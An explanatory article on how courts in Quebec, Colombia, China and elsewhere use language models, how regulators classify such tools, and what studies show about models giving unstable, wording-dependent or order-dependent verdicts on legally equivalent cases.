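# Fairness and consistency of language models in judicial decision support

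## How courts use language models, and what treating like cases alike requires

Judicial decision support is any help a judge gets in preparing or reaching a decision. Clerks have long provided it, and for some decades courts have also had software that, for example, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The newest source is large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. These programs learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and respond to a written request, called a prompt, by producing more text.

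The help a language model gives a judge can range from slight to close to judging. A model may summarise a file of several hundred pages or draft the reasons for a ruling the judge has already decided on. It may also suggest a criminal sentence or recommend which side should win. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists sorting incoming cases, drafting documents and reviewing decisions among judges' current uses of these models.

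Equality before the law requires that two people whose cases match in every legally relevant respect get the same result. If a model produces different results for them, or if its errors harm one group more than another, that unfairness can affect the decisions of every court that relies on the model.

### What judges do with the models

In the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 volunteer judges, about 11% of the court, used nine AI tools between December 2025 and March 2026. The tools corrected and translated text, looked up articles of the legal codes and formatted citations. Revising text was the most common use. The court limited the tools to preparatory work and ruled out the final drafting of judgments, so the judges did not use them for anything close to suggesting an outcome. It ran the trial because several of its judges were already using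 ChatGPT and similar products on their own, with no rules about confidentiality or checking.

In January 2023, a Colombian judge ruled for a boy with autism whose health insurer charged fees for his treatment. The judge had put questions to ChatGPT and copied its answers into the ruling. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Corte Constitucional de Colombia considered whether a judge or a machine had decided the case. It found no breach of due process because the judge had stated a position, identified the constitutional rules and the precedent, and resolved the dispute before asking ChatGPT anything. However, it held that the judge had not fully met the standards of transparency and responsibility.

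La Página reported that Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at the Universidad del Rosario, put the judge's questions to ChatGPT again and got different answers. Because the judge had already decided the case, different answers would have changed the supporting text but not the result. They could have affected the result if the judge had consulted ChatGPT before deciding.

China has the largest documented programme. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a court in Shenzhen that systematically uses a model to write judicial opinions, arguably the first court in the world to do so. They found that the judge normally makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to fit it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. Zheng (2026) reported, citing the city's Intermediate People's Court, that Shenzhen judges handled an average of 744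 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that dozens of other cities will now get the system. The Hainan High People's Court also drafts judgments with AI, which cuts writing time by 70% according to the AI Justice Atlas (2025), an Oxford University project. The Supreme People's Court introduced its own legal model, Faxin, in November 2024, and Sprick (2026), in *AI for China’s Courts*, regards its introduction as a significant step towards AI throughout the legal system.

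Not every Chinese account fits the Shenzhen order of work. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) described a civil case against a property management company in which the judge, Zhao Yating, generated more than 70% of the draft judgment with one click after the hearing. Zhao called "the reasoning and outcome" highly satisfactory. The draft therefore presumably included an outcome, but the account does not make clear whether Zhao had decided on it beforehand.

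There is much more US evidence on how many judges use AI than on what they use it for. The Queens Daily Eagle (2026), in *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, reported a Northwestern University survey in which more than 60% of the federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22% used one weekly or daily. These figures cover any AI tool and any task. The known failures have been in drafting. For instance, an order by Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi named the wrong parties and contained allegations that the plaintiffs had never made. Heavy use is not universal. Justice Emilios Kyrou of Australia's Federal Court said in a speech that generative AI had yet to have a "significant impact" on how judges there personally do their work (Neilson, *‘Lack of uniformity’*, 2026).

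The Quebec tools clearly do not suggest an outcome. Nor do the Colombian and Shenzhen practices, as long as the judge decides first. Zhao's case may be an exception, and the American survey does not settle the question. Researchers who test models for fairness usually ask for the outcome itself, such as a prison term or a verdict, which goes further than most of what courts admit to. But the difference is small, because a judge who reads a finished draft before forming a view has received a recommendation, whatever the tool's official purpose, and may be swayed by it.

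### The current rules

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The stated reason, in Recital 61, is to address "potential biases, errors and opacity". High-risk systems are lawful, but their developers and users have duties such as risk management and human oversight.

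Those duties will not apply to court tools until 2 December 2027, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. A system already on the market by then falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also gives developers and users a legal basis, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive personal data when they need it to detect and correct bias.

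Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, also sorts tools by task, but it sets a different boundary between low and high risk. Its *Anexo da Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) classifies drafting text for a ruling as low risk as long as the judge gives the instructions and settles the final version. Weighing evidence and drawing conclusions about how the law applies to the facts are both high risk. Courts must audit high-risk tools regularly.

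Quebec's courts took the strictest position, in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which four chief judges signed on 31 August 2026 for all the province's judicial courts. The chief judges write that a judge must not use generative AI if the purpose or effect is to determine the legal outcome, assess credibility or formulate the reasons for a decision. But a few lines earlier they list determining the outcome of a dispute among uses that are "not recommended", and they describe the whole text as recommendations, which guide judges but do not bind them.

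The three approaches are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same task. The European column follows the examples in *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a guidance page from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

| Task | European Union | Brazil | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the style of a judge's text | Exempt from the high-risk duties | Low risk | Acceptable under conditions, but not for draft judgments |
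| Building a chronology or summary | Chronology outside the high-risk class; a summary that selects key arguments may fall inside it | Low risk under human supervision | Acceptable if strictly descriptive |
| Drafting the reasons | High-risk | Low risk if the judge instructs and finalises | Advised against |
| Applying the law to the facts | High-risk | High risk | Advised against; not to be used to determine the outcome |

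Jurisdictions differ on the third row, the Shenzhen order of work, in which the judge decides and the model writes the reasons. It would probably count as low risk in Brazil and high-risk in the European Union, and the chief judges of Quebec advise against it altogether. According to the AI Justice Atlas, China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings. The Supreme People's Court issued guidance in 2022 that confines AI to an assisting role, and its president, Zhang Jun, repeated the point in March 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026).

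The second row also presents a difficulty, because a summary leaves things out, and whoever chooses what to leave out has begun to judge. The Quebec chief judges allow a tool to help record what a witness said and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. The distinction is sensible, but summarizing a thousand-page file in ten pages almost inevitably requires some choice about relevance.

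Some of these rules work only if someone can measure bias. Under the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), a court that finds discriminatory bias in a tool must correct it or suspend the tool, and must withdraw the tool permanently if the bias cannot be removed. To apply this rule, a court needs a test for bias, and the test requires a definition of equal treatment.

### Like cases, and who decides what "like" means

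The usual definition starts from a principle that goes back at least to Aristotle: treat like cases alike, and different cases differently. But no two cases are alike in every respect. Two burglars may be a year apart in age or stand trial on different days of the week. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the principle remains an empty form until something else establishes which resemblances and differences are relevant.

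In a court, it is mostly the local law that determines which differences between cases matter. Statutes, sentencing guidelines and precedents make certain facts count, such as the value of the stolen goods or a previous conviction. Extra-legal factors, such as the judge's religion or the town where the defendant was born, should make no difference. Two cases that differ only in extra-legal factors are legally equivalent, so treating like cases alike requires the same outcome in both.

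The same fact can be relevant in one case and irrelevant in another. A defendant's occupation is normally irrelevant, so a nurse and an accountant who steal the same sum in the same way should get the same sentence. But in a bribery case, the outcome may depend on whether the person who took the money was a public official, because many legal systems define the offence, or its gravity, by that fact. Wealth should not affect the length of a prison term, but some countries set fines in proportion to income. In the Colombian case about the boy with autism, the Constitutional Court gave his family's extreme poverty as one of its reasons for ordering the insurer to pay for transport to his medical appointments.

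If a researcher changes the defendant in a bribery case from a shopkeeper to a tax inspector and the model's answer changes, the model may well be right. People who build test sets, such as JudiFair with its 177,100 altered Chinese criminal cases, must therefore check whether each fact they change is irrelevant to that offence under that country's law. Some facts are hard to classify because they have no legal weight themselves but suggest something that does. For example, if an employed defendant is made unemployed, a reader may infer that the defendant is less able to compensate the victim, and courts in many places may take compensation into account.

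The principle also requires treating different cases differently. A model that answered "24 months" to every criminal file would treat like cases alike, but it would be useless because it would ignore the differences between cases. A good consistency score is meaningful only if the same model also responds to the facts that should matter.

Courts owe people reasons for their sentences, and chance is not a reason a court could give a defendant for serving eight months longer than someone with a legally equivalent case. This is true even if a model in effect draws each sentence from the same lottery, so that every defendant has the same odds and nobody is singled out. Equal odds are arguably fair in one way, which is a reason to distinguish random variation from discrimination.

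### How a model arrives at a sentence

The lottery comparison is fairly close to how a language model works. The model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

Suppose the draft has reached the words "a prison term of". Treat each possible term as a single token, and suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to 24 months, 30% to 18 months and 10% to 30 months. The software then picks one of these terms at random, weighted by its probability. A run is one submission of a prompt and the answer it returns. If the draft reached this point in 100 runs, about 60 would continue with 24 months, about 30 with 18 months and about 10 with 30 months.

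Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most probable token more likely to be chosen. At 0.5, the probabilities in this example become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which removes the deliberate randomness, although answers can still vary for technical reasons. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. A judge using an ordinary chat product usually does not see or control this setting.

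A low temperature makes a model's answers more consistent but not more correct. If the sentence it is most likely to recommend for defendants from a certain region is too harsh, it will recommend that sentence every time at temperature 0.

Real answers involve hundreds or thousands of such draws, and each one affects those that follow. If an early draw leads the draft to call a burglary "planned" rather than "impulsive", a longer prison term will tend to become more likely. If the draft gives the term first, the reasons that follow will usually fit it, whatever its length. A well-argued draft is therefore weak evidence that a second run would recommend the same term.

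### Instability, bias and imbalanced inaccuracy

An invented case helps distinguish the three faults. A man with no previous convictions breaks into a shop at night and empties the till. Experienced judges agree that the right sentence is 24 months. Their court is trying out a model that suggests sentences.

If a clerk submits the same case file to a model three times, it might return sentences of 20, 24 and then 28 months. Getting different outcomes from identical text is called instability. Nobody has been favoured in this example, but a real defendant would receive only one of those sentences, and which one would be a matter of luck.

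The clerk now prepares a counterfactual pair, two versions of the file that differ in one stated fact. In one the man was born in the city, and in the other he was born elsewhere. Birthplace has no legal bearing on the sentence, and Hu and colleagues give geographic origin and gender as examples of grounds on which a model should not discriminate. After many runs of each version, the model's suggested sentences average 24 months for the man born in the city and 27 months for the man born elsewhere. If other burglary files show a similar gap in the same direction, the model has a bias, meaning a systematic shift of outcomes for or against a group, whether or not there is any hostility or intent behind it.

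The clerk needed many runs because the model is so unstable that single runs could give 20 months for one version and 28 for the other by chance. A model can also be inconsistent without leaning against either group. Across a hundred different files, changing the birthplace might lengthen some sentences and shorten others by the same amount. The average would not move, but the model would be treating legally equivalent cases differently.

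Imbalanced inaccuracy is easier to overlook because a comparison of averages can miss it. If four separate burglaries each deserve 24 months, a model might suggest 23 and 25 months for the two defendants born in the city, and 18 and 30 months for the two born elsewhere. Both pairs average 24 months, but the suggestions are off by one month for each defendant born in the city and by six months for each defendant born elsewhere.

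The clerk can detect this fault only by knowing that 24 months was the right answer. Comparing the model's answers with one another reveals instability and bias, but detecting inaccuracy requires an outside reference, which in practice is often the sentence a human judge gave. If those judges were harsher on people born elsewhere, a model that copied them exactly would be rated perfectly accurate for both groups.

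## Different answers to the same case asked twice

Instability is the easiest of the three faults to test for, because a researcher can submit the same text repeatedly and count the answers. Gutiérrez did this informally with the Colombian judge's questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports a systematic test with 30,000 runs on American appeals.

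### 500 split decisions, 20 runs each

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme wanted questions that competent lawyers would find difficult. The US federal Courts of Appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, usually decide cases in panels of three judges. The researchers took 500 decisions in which one of the judges dissented. They dropped very short decisions, which tend to be decided on simple points of procedure, and very long ones, which are hard to condense. They also left out lawsuits based on state law, because it differs from state to state.

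OpenAI's o1 model then condensed each decision into five paragraphs, three of facts and one with the best arguments for each side. It changed the names, since the models under test had almost certainly seen the published opinions in training. It was instructed to present both sides with equal strength and give no hint of who had won. The questions averaged 665 words, and each ended by asking which party should prevail.

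The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro every question 20 times each at temperature 0. They also set the other available controls to minimize randomness, which for GPT-4o included fixing the seed, the number from which software generates random draws.

They scored each model's stability on each question by dividing the number of runs that gave the more common answer by the total number of runs:

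stability = runs giving the more common answer / all runs

If 14 of 20 runs favour one party and 6 favour the other, the stability score is 14/20, or 70%. With two possible answers, the score can range from 50%, an even split, to 100%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model unstable on a question if its score is below 100%, which happens if even one of the 20 runs gives a different answer from the rest.

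| Model | Temperature | Unstable questions | 95% margin (points) | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | ±2.7 | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | ±4.3 | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | ±4.4 | 46.4% |
| o1 | 1 | 14 of 50 (28%) | ±12 | Not reported |

The o1 model, which reasons at length before it answers, received only 50 of the questions because it was expensive to run. It was more stable than GPT-4o at temperature 0, even though OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1. If the two models were equally stable, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 4% of the time. A low temperature setting is therefore a poor guide to which of two models will be more stable.

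One of the least stable questions came from *Lanphere & Urbaniak v. State of Colorado*, a 1994 case in which a law partnership and others challenged Colorado's ban on using records of traffic and alcohol charges to send advertisements to the people charged. The result depended largely on whether the ban went further than the state's interest required. Stability was 60% for GPT-4o, 55% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. Each time, the model's analysis of whether the ban met this standard matched its ruling.

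A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight each argument received. A judge who carefully read just one of the drafts would therefore find nothing wrong with it.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme conclude that GPT-4o and Claude agreed with the judges slightly more often than chance, and Gemini less often. But their margins of error, about one percentage point, treat each model's 10,000 answers as independent, even though the 20 answers to each question are mostly the same. Counting the 500 questions instead widens the margins to roughly four points, and none of the three models is then clearly different from chance. The models agreed with each other much more often, between 70% and 79% of the time. One explanation the researchers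 offer is that o1's summaries tilted some questions towards one side, while the judges had the full record.

### What the score means for two litigants

Suppose two people bring identical cases and the court runs the model once for each. Let q be the probability that a run gives the less common answer. The probability that the first person gets that answer and the second gets the other is q(1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely, so they get opposite answers with probability 2q(1 − q).

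At q = 0.3, the chance that two identical cases get opposite results is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, even though the corresponding stability of 70% sounds tolerable. For GPT-4o on the Colorado question, q was about 0.4, which gives 48%. At q = 0.05 the chance falls to 9.5%, and it cannot exceed 50% at any value of q.

GPT-4o was unstable on 43% of questions, but two litigants with identical cases would get different answers less often than that. Even if it split evenly between two answers on every unstable question, the two litigants would get different answers on only half of those questions, or 21.5% of the whole set. The true figure is presumably lower, because many of GPT-4o's unstable questions had scores just under 100%.

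Twenty runs will miss some unstable questions, so the shares in the table are minimums. If q is 0.05, the chance that all 20 runs agree is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, so the test detects the instability only about 64% of the time. At q = 0.01, it does so about 18% of the time. A 95% chance of detecting a q of 0.05 would require 59 runs. Twenty unanimous runs are reassuring but still compatible with a q as high as about 0.14.

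### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature 0, a model would produce the same text every time if it calculated exactly the same probabilities, but on a commercial server the probabilities often differ very slightly between runs.

The differences come from rounding in the enormous number of additions a language model does for every token. A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the sum is rounded. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

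Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not inspect the companies' systems, but they suggested some likely causes: a varying order of addition, servers with different hardware, and work divided differently among processors. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, calls the usual explanation (rounding combined with parallel processing) "not entirely wrong" but incomplete. The same large calculation, repeated 1,000 times on the same graphics chip, gives the same result to the last digit, so something else has to change the order of addition.

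The same case can get different answers mainly because the load on the server varies, according to a post quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). A provider groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. The size of the batch can affect how the chip divides up its sums, and therefore how it rounds the totals. A court using such a service neither sees nor controls the batch, and the number of other people using the server is clearly an extra-legal factor.

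Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. If a draft on the Colorado law has reached "the restriction is", and the probabilities of "reasonable" and "excessive" match to five decimal places, a rounding difference can determine which word comes next. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change a model's answers. The effect was especially large in models that reason at length, where a small difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

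Engineers can remove the variation caused by batch size. In the Thinking Machines test, 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different texts. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change slowed a test job from 26 seconds to 42.

It is unclear how much exactly repeatable software would improve fairness. If a model favors each party in half of its runs, such software would pick the same party every time, but the choice might depend on how a chip rounds numbers. Litigants also do not file identically worded papers, so their prompts would differ anyway.

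### Newer models and easier questions

The experiment used models from 2024, but the Association for Computing Machinery published the paper in its conference proceedings in 2026. Evidence on later models comes mostly from other tasks, and it suggests that instability persists and depends heavily on the question.

*What the Window Does Not Contain* (Alam, 2026) tested models on questions about real venture-financing filings, such as what share of a company an investor would own after a funding round. Each model answered each question 20 times at temperature 0.7, which adds randomness. Even so, the ten larger systems were unstable on between 6 and 29 of about 427 questions, or 1.4% to 6.8%. Two very small models were unstable on 132 and 162 questions. These questions have definite answers, and the larger systems got at least 94% of them right, which left little room for variation. The contrast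 with 43% and 50% on the split appeals therefore reflects both easier questions and newer models, but these two experiments don't show how much each contributed.

Alam also found that answers varied more often when the extract shown to the model lacked the evidence needed to answer, which could be a problem for courts with incomplete files. But the missing evidence may not have been the cause, because the variation did not clearly fall when Alam supplied the missing passages for ten such questions.

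In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent each model the same request 12 times for each of 30 contracts, asking whether the contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a particular statement. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times for all 30 contracts, Claude Sonnet 5 for 29 and GPT-5.6 Terra for 24.

More recent models can also give different answers at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two chatbot answers was better for each of 50 prompts, ten times per prompt, at temperature 0. Its verdict varied on ten of the prompts, and on those about a third of all pairs of runs disagreed. The overall winner was the same in every round. That stability is useful for ranking chatbots, but it doesn't help a litigant whose single case might be decided differently on another run.

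Courts that acknowledge using language models mostly report using them for preparatory work, where the output can also vary between runs. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that lists the legal issues in a court judgment. Its developers ran it twice on 50 judgments with the same prompt, model version, temperature and seed. The two runs produced the same issues for 30 of the judgments. For each of the other 20, at least one issue appeared in only one run. Across all 50 judgments, about one in five listed issues had no match in the other run. A judge who relied on one list could overlook an issue that appeared only in the other.

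### Is the law undecided, or the model?

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose their cases for difficulty, so perhaps the models vary because the law does not settle the answer. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, notes that many legal questions have more than one acceptable answer, and quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's contrast between tennis line calls, which a machine can settle to the millimetre, and legal decisions, which "often involve gray areas". Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, drew five of their test cases from the same 500 questions because they treat a dissent as a sign that competent experts disagree and that no uncontroversial right answer exists. If three experienced judges could not agree about a case, a model that gives different answers to it has not obviously made a mistake.

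In experiments outside the law, answers changed on close questions but not on clear ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes repeated grading by Jev, a system that assigns probabilities to predetermined answers instead of writing text. Every verdict that changed had an average probability between 40% and 60%. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a model compared pairs of chatbot answers, and 21.2% of its outcomes changed on a rerun, but none changed where one answer was plainly better. It would therefore be wrong to apply the 43% figure to a court's whole caseload, most of which is probably much easier.

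Yet which of the 500 questions got unstable answers depended mostly on the model, not on how unsettled the law was. If unsettled law were the main cause, all three models should have been unstable on the same questions. If their instability were completely unrelated, all three would be expected to be unstable on about 11.5 questions (500 × 0.106 × 0.430 × 0.504). The actual number was 24, which is more than chance but still small given that Gemini alone was unstable on 252. The correlations between the models' stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, so one model's scores account for at most about 3% of the variation in another's. These correlations may understate the role of difficulty, because every question in the set was hard.

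A separate objection is that chance should not decide a case, even where the law leaves the answer open. Virginia's Supreme Court removed Judge James Shull from the bench after he tossed a coin to resolve a difficult child custody dispute, even though either parent might have had a respectable claim. The legal scholar Adam Samaha, whom Blair-Stanek and Van Durme quote, ranks deciding by coin toss "among the most serious forms of judicial misconduct".

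Suttle and Lillis give a reason why the complaint seems right to methodical lawyers. When the law permits either answer, legal systems entrust the choice to a person selected for good judgment and expect the decision to be that person's own. If chance decides, nobody has exercised that judgment. Litigants already face some luck in which judges hear their appeal, but a published ruling narrows the question for later cases. An answer from a model that starts afresh with each run does not.

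Shull knew his coin toss was random, but a judge who runs a model once sees a single well-argued draft, with no sign that 8 runs in 20 would have gone the other way. Seeing all 20 would help the judge, because the split would show that the case was close, at least for that model.

### The same wrong answer every time

*Prompting from the bench* (2025), which concerns models' use in interpreting legal language, discusses the distinction between a reliability gap, where a model's answers are not reproducible, and an epistemic gap, where they do not accurately measure what people understand the words to mean. Making a model's answers fully reproducible might not make them any more accurate.

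Zhang and colleagues could check for both because human annotators had already provided reference answers for their contracts. The results below cover 12 identical requests for each of the 30 contracts.

| System | Right all 12 times | Same wrong answer all 12 times | Answer varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| Jev | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 2 | 6 |

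Gemini gave the same answer every time it was asked about a contract, but it was wrong about one contract in six. Terra's answers varied the most, and it had the fewest errors that it repeated every time. All four systems had similar overall accuracy, between 80% and 84%. Thirty contracts are too few to rank the systems, but they are enough to show that measuring stability cannot replace testing for correctness.

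A larger sample of 93 other contracts showed the same thing, although the researchers also varied the form of the request. Jev gave the same answer every time on 84 contracts, more than any of the other three systems, and 17 of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 76, and 6 of those answers were wrong. In 13 of Jev's 17 repeated errors, the contract did not address the statement, but Jev kept answering that the contract supported or contradicted it. In a real dispute, such an error would mean finding a right or prohibition that the parties had not written into the contract.

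Taking a majority vote over several runs can settle an answer that varies between runs, but repetition cannot expose a mistake that every run makes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match a 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

Models can be both consistent and correct. For *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and models to predict it from the rest. Practising lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%, and differently trained models kept giving the same answer. The experiment is partly a reply to *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026), which argues that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Hiding a term creates a ground truth only for what the parties wrote, not for whether Colorado's restriction went too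 far, where the only available reference is a divided court.

The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. That was still better than any of the human groups. If a court used such a model to fill gaps in contracts, the errors would mainly affect people with unusual agreements. Several models giving the same answer would not be good evidence that they had read an unusual agreement correctly.

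## Different answers when the same case is presented differently

Two people with legally equivalent cases almost never submit identical papers to the court. Their lawyers choose different words, the two sides' briefs may appear in a different order, and one person may have a far better lawyer or a case that has angered people online. A model could therefore give these two people different results even if it gives the same answer every time researchers resubmit one text.

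Most of these differences are extra-legal factors. A judge should ignore the order of the briefs, the mood of the public, and changes in a question's phrasing that don't alter its meaning. It is harder to say whether a judge should ignore the quality of the argument, because courts listen to lawyers on the understanding that a good argument may change the outcome.

### Rewording the question

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. Dictionaries did not settle the question, so Newsom asked chatbots what the word ordinarily means and discussed their answers in a separate opinion. The answers did not decide the case. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, call Newsom's approach brittle. They attribute much of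 the problem to the chat window, which shows one answer from one model and not what another phrasing would have produced. *Generative Misinterpretation* likens such experiments to a survey with a single respondent and an interviewer who improvises the questions.

*Prompting from the bench* tested 15 models on 138 short insurance disputes of this kind, phrasing the question about each dispute in nine ways that should all lead to the same result. One version asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and another used "no or yes". Others asked whether the policyholder was not covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two lettered options was right.

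All nine phrasings produced the same verdict in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of dispute and model. GPT-4 was the most consistent model, but it gave the same verdict for every phrasing in only five disputes. In another 63, one phrasing produced a different verdict from the other eight.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a court choosing a model today. Most of the models were small, and the researchers took each verdict from the probabilities of the first token, so no model could reason before answering. Some of the phrasings would also confuse a person, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. Four of the nine phrasings, three of which used disagreement or negation, accounted for 67% of the verdicts that differed from a model's majority verdict. But the other five phrasings still agreed on only 33% of the items.

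Anyone with a stake in the outcome could reword the question until the model gives the answer they want, which *Prompting from the bench* calls "prompt shopping". A judge might do the same innocently, by rephrasing a question until the answer seems right.

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested rewording on a larger scale, with 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions, and concluded that the models were too sensitive to phrasing to be reliable judges. Arbel and Hoffman, whose earlier work supplied the five questions, object that Choi measured how widely a model's probabilities spread, whereas a litigant cares about the verdict. If rewording moves the probability of "covered" from 95% to 70%, "covered" is still the more likely answer.

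Arbel and Hoffman used Choi's reported numbers to estimate how often paraphrasing a question flipped GPT-4.1's verdict. On two of the five questions, the verdict flipped for at most 1.8% and 3.0% of paraphrases, and on a third for 2% to 9%. On the other two, it flipped for 28% to 52% and 31% to 47%, which is close to a coin toss. Arbel and Hoffman also note that Choi's two measures of confidence give very different results. For one question, one measure implies that at least 28% of verdicts flip, while the other implies at most 3.5%.

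The reply works for software that always returns the most probable answer. An ordinary chat product draws its answer at random according to the probabilities. If the probability of granting cover is 95%, about one run in 20 would deny it, and at 70% about six in 20 would. Rewording a case can therefore make a litigant's chances much worse even if the most probable verdict stays the same.

Although only two questions had frequent flips, they matter because they may be the kind judges ask most. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to chatbots mostly for difficult questions, and Newsom had thought about the trampoline for "hours and hours (and hours)". If they are right, judges will seldom ask the easy questions that models answer consistently.

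Arbel and Hoffman's own data show a similar effect. For each of 145 recent contracts, they asked models whether one party should win the dispute and, in a separate session, whether the other party should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman say the answers "rarely changed", but the result depended on which party the question named in roughly one dispute in seven.

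### Another language, or an extra "not"

Some courts work in more than one language, and a judge in Quebec should get the same help from a model in French as in English. The closest recent evidence is *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026), which had models grade emotional-support conversations between a helper and a client. These conversations are very different from court cases, but the model, like a judge, has to read a rule, read what someone did, and say whether they followed the rule.

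Han and Kim used 12 rules, such as asking about the client's situation before giving advice, each in Korean and English and in four sentence forms. A plain requirement meant the same as a version with a negation, and a version that began with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") meant the same as one that ended with an exception. Six inexpensive models from three companies graded 60 translated conversations and 144 short invented ones.

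Models from different companies agreed less when the rules were in Korean (Cohen's kappa of 0.687) than when they were in English (0.745). A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is complete agreement. Switching a plain rule between Korean and English changed the same model's verdict in 10.8% of cases, compared with 15% to 16% for the other three sentence forms. Switching between two forms with the same meaning within one language changed 11% to 15% of verdicts.

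One of the rules required the counsellor to end with a summary. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that a counsellor had done so, but when the rule was worded as a double negative in Korean, the model ruled that the counsellor had broken it. A judge who checked only whether the model had understood the evidence would have missed this error.

The models varied widely in how often they changed their verdict between equivalent forms. On the invented conversations with Korean rules, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 3.8% of cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 24.3%. Han and Kim separately ran a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning switched on. It changed its verdict between the plain and negated forms in 3.5% of cases and never changed it between the other pair.

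Claude had also written the rules, which may have given the Claude models an advantage. No human checked the rules before the experiment, so some of the supposedly equivalent sentences may not be quite equivalent. The Claude models did not cause the gap between Korean and English, however, since it widened when Han and Kim left them out. Statutes are full of negations, conditions and exceptions, so the same weakness could well appear in legal work, but only a test on legal rules would show how often.

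### Whose argument comes first

Procedural rules usually determine which side speaks first, and the order gives neither side a legal advantage. A model that favours the first or last argument it reads is therefore responding to an extra-legal factor.

The main evidence comes from Suttle and Lillis, who tested how models respond to competing lawyers. They used 15 cases that had divided the judges who heard them. Five came from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's set of American appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, and each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case.

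The advocates wrote half their arguments from the facts and the central legal question alone. For the other half, they also saw a summary of the real parties' arguments. With five arguments per side under each condition, each advocate wrote 300 and the four together wrote 1,200.

Twenty judge set-ups then made about 24,000 decisions on the cases. Most of the set-ups came in pairs that used the same model with different amounts of reasoning before it answered. In each trial, the judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side. The two arguments came from different advocates and appeared in random order. The model had to decide as a court in that country would.

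To isolate the effect of order, Suttle and Lillis took every trial in which GPT-4o argued against GPT-5.1 and swapped the positions of the two sides. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge model.

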